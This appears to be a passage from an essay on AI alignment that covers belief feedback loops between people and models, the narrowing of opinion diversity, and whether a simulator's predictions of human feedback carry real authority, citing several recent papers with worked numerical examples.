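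An example shows why both are needed. Suppose people think a false claim is 60% likely (odds of 1.5 to 1). A model learns this from them and repeats it. If they treat its answer as independent evidence of the same strength, they multiply the odds by 1.5 and reach 69%. The next model learns and repeats the new figure. After two more rounds they are 96% sure, though no one has learned anything about the claim. If they recognised their own opinion coming back to them, they would stay at 60%.

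The paper then simulates the loop and finds that the population's knowledge and values become more alike. Diversity starts to fall well before beliefs are locked in, so a drop in diversity could serve as an early warning. To detect it, researchers would have to measure the spread of opinion as well as the average. Suppose half of a population is 80% sure of something and the other half is 20% sure. A model learns the average, and in each round both groups move a quarter of the way towards it. After five rounds they are at 57% and 43%. The average is still 50%, so a survey that reported only the average would show no change.

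The paper's evidence from real users comes from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Suh and colleagues used to train their user simulator. The range of concepts in these conversations narrowed when new model versions came out, which the paper describes as partial support for its hypothesis. That caution is warranted because a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. Simulated raters could add to the narrowing, because the simulated people in PRISM-X differed from one another less than real people did.

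### Whether a prediction carries authority

Researchers disagree about whether developers could treat a simulator's predictions as real human feedback in training, even if the simulator could perfectly predict what people would say now or in fifty years.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to stand in for individuals in discussions aimed at consensus. They consider a model a good representative if putting it in the person's place leads the group to an equivalent decision. This comes close to saying that accurate prediction is enough to represent someone. The best argument for that view comes from RLHF. A reward model predicts what raters would say about millions of answers that nobody has rated, and few people object to that in principle. If prediction is acceptable there, the only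 remaining question seems to be how accurate it is.

The argument is stronger for future values, because developers can't ask people who haven't been born. In *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, an application to fund work following on from ProgressGym, Qiu argues that leaving future values out carries a risk, because people are still deeply confused about questions such as consciousness, and AI systems that keep repeating today's answers could make those answers permanent. Qiu thinks this could be worse than extinction, because it could perpetuate present suffering.

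Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, a review of proposals to replace human participants in research and AI development with language models. They argue that these proposals conflict with the values behind involving people, including representation and inclusion. Greater accuracy would not remove this objection. If the brother correctly predicts that his sister would forgive him, she still hasn't forgiven him. She might want to hear an apology first, set a condition, or decide that he had no business assuming. Similarly, a poll that always predicted the winner could not replace an election, because people would lose the power to surprise their government and remove it.

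The comparison with RLHF doesn't fully answer this. Raters know that they are giving judgements, and a developer can ask them whether the reward model reflects what they meant. Nobody can yet ask the people of 2075. By the time someone can, assistants trained on the prediction will have spent decades talking to them and their parents. The assistants may have made the prediction come true, so its accuracy would be evidence of their influence as much as of foresight.

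Qiu's own proposals fall on both sides of this distinction. One is to build alignment methods that move a model's values forward, which would let a prediction override what people currently think. Another is to have AI systems ask people Socratic questions so that they think harder about their own moral views. The second is slower and may never reach the conclusions that a good forecast would, but people would make any change in values themselves. However, a skilled questioner can lead people to a conclusion chosen in advance.
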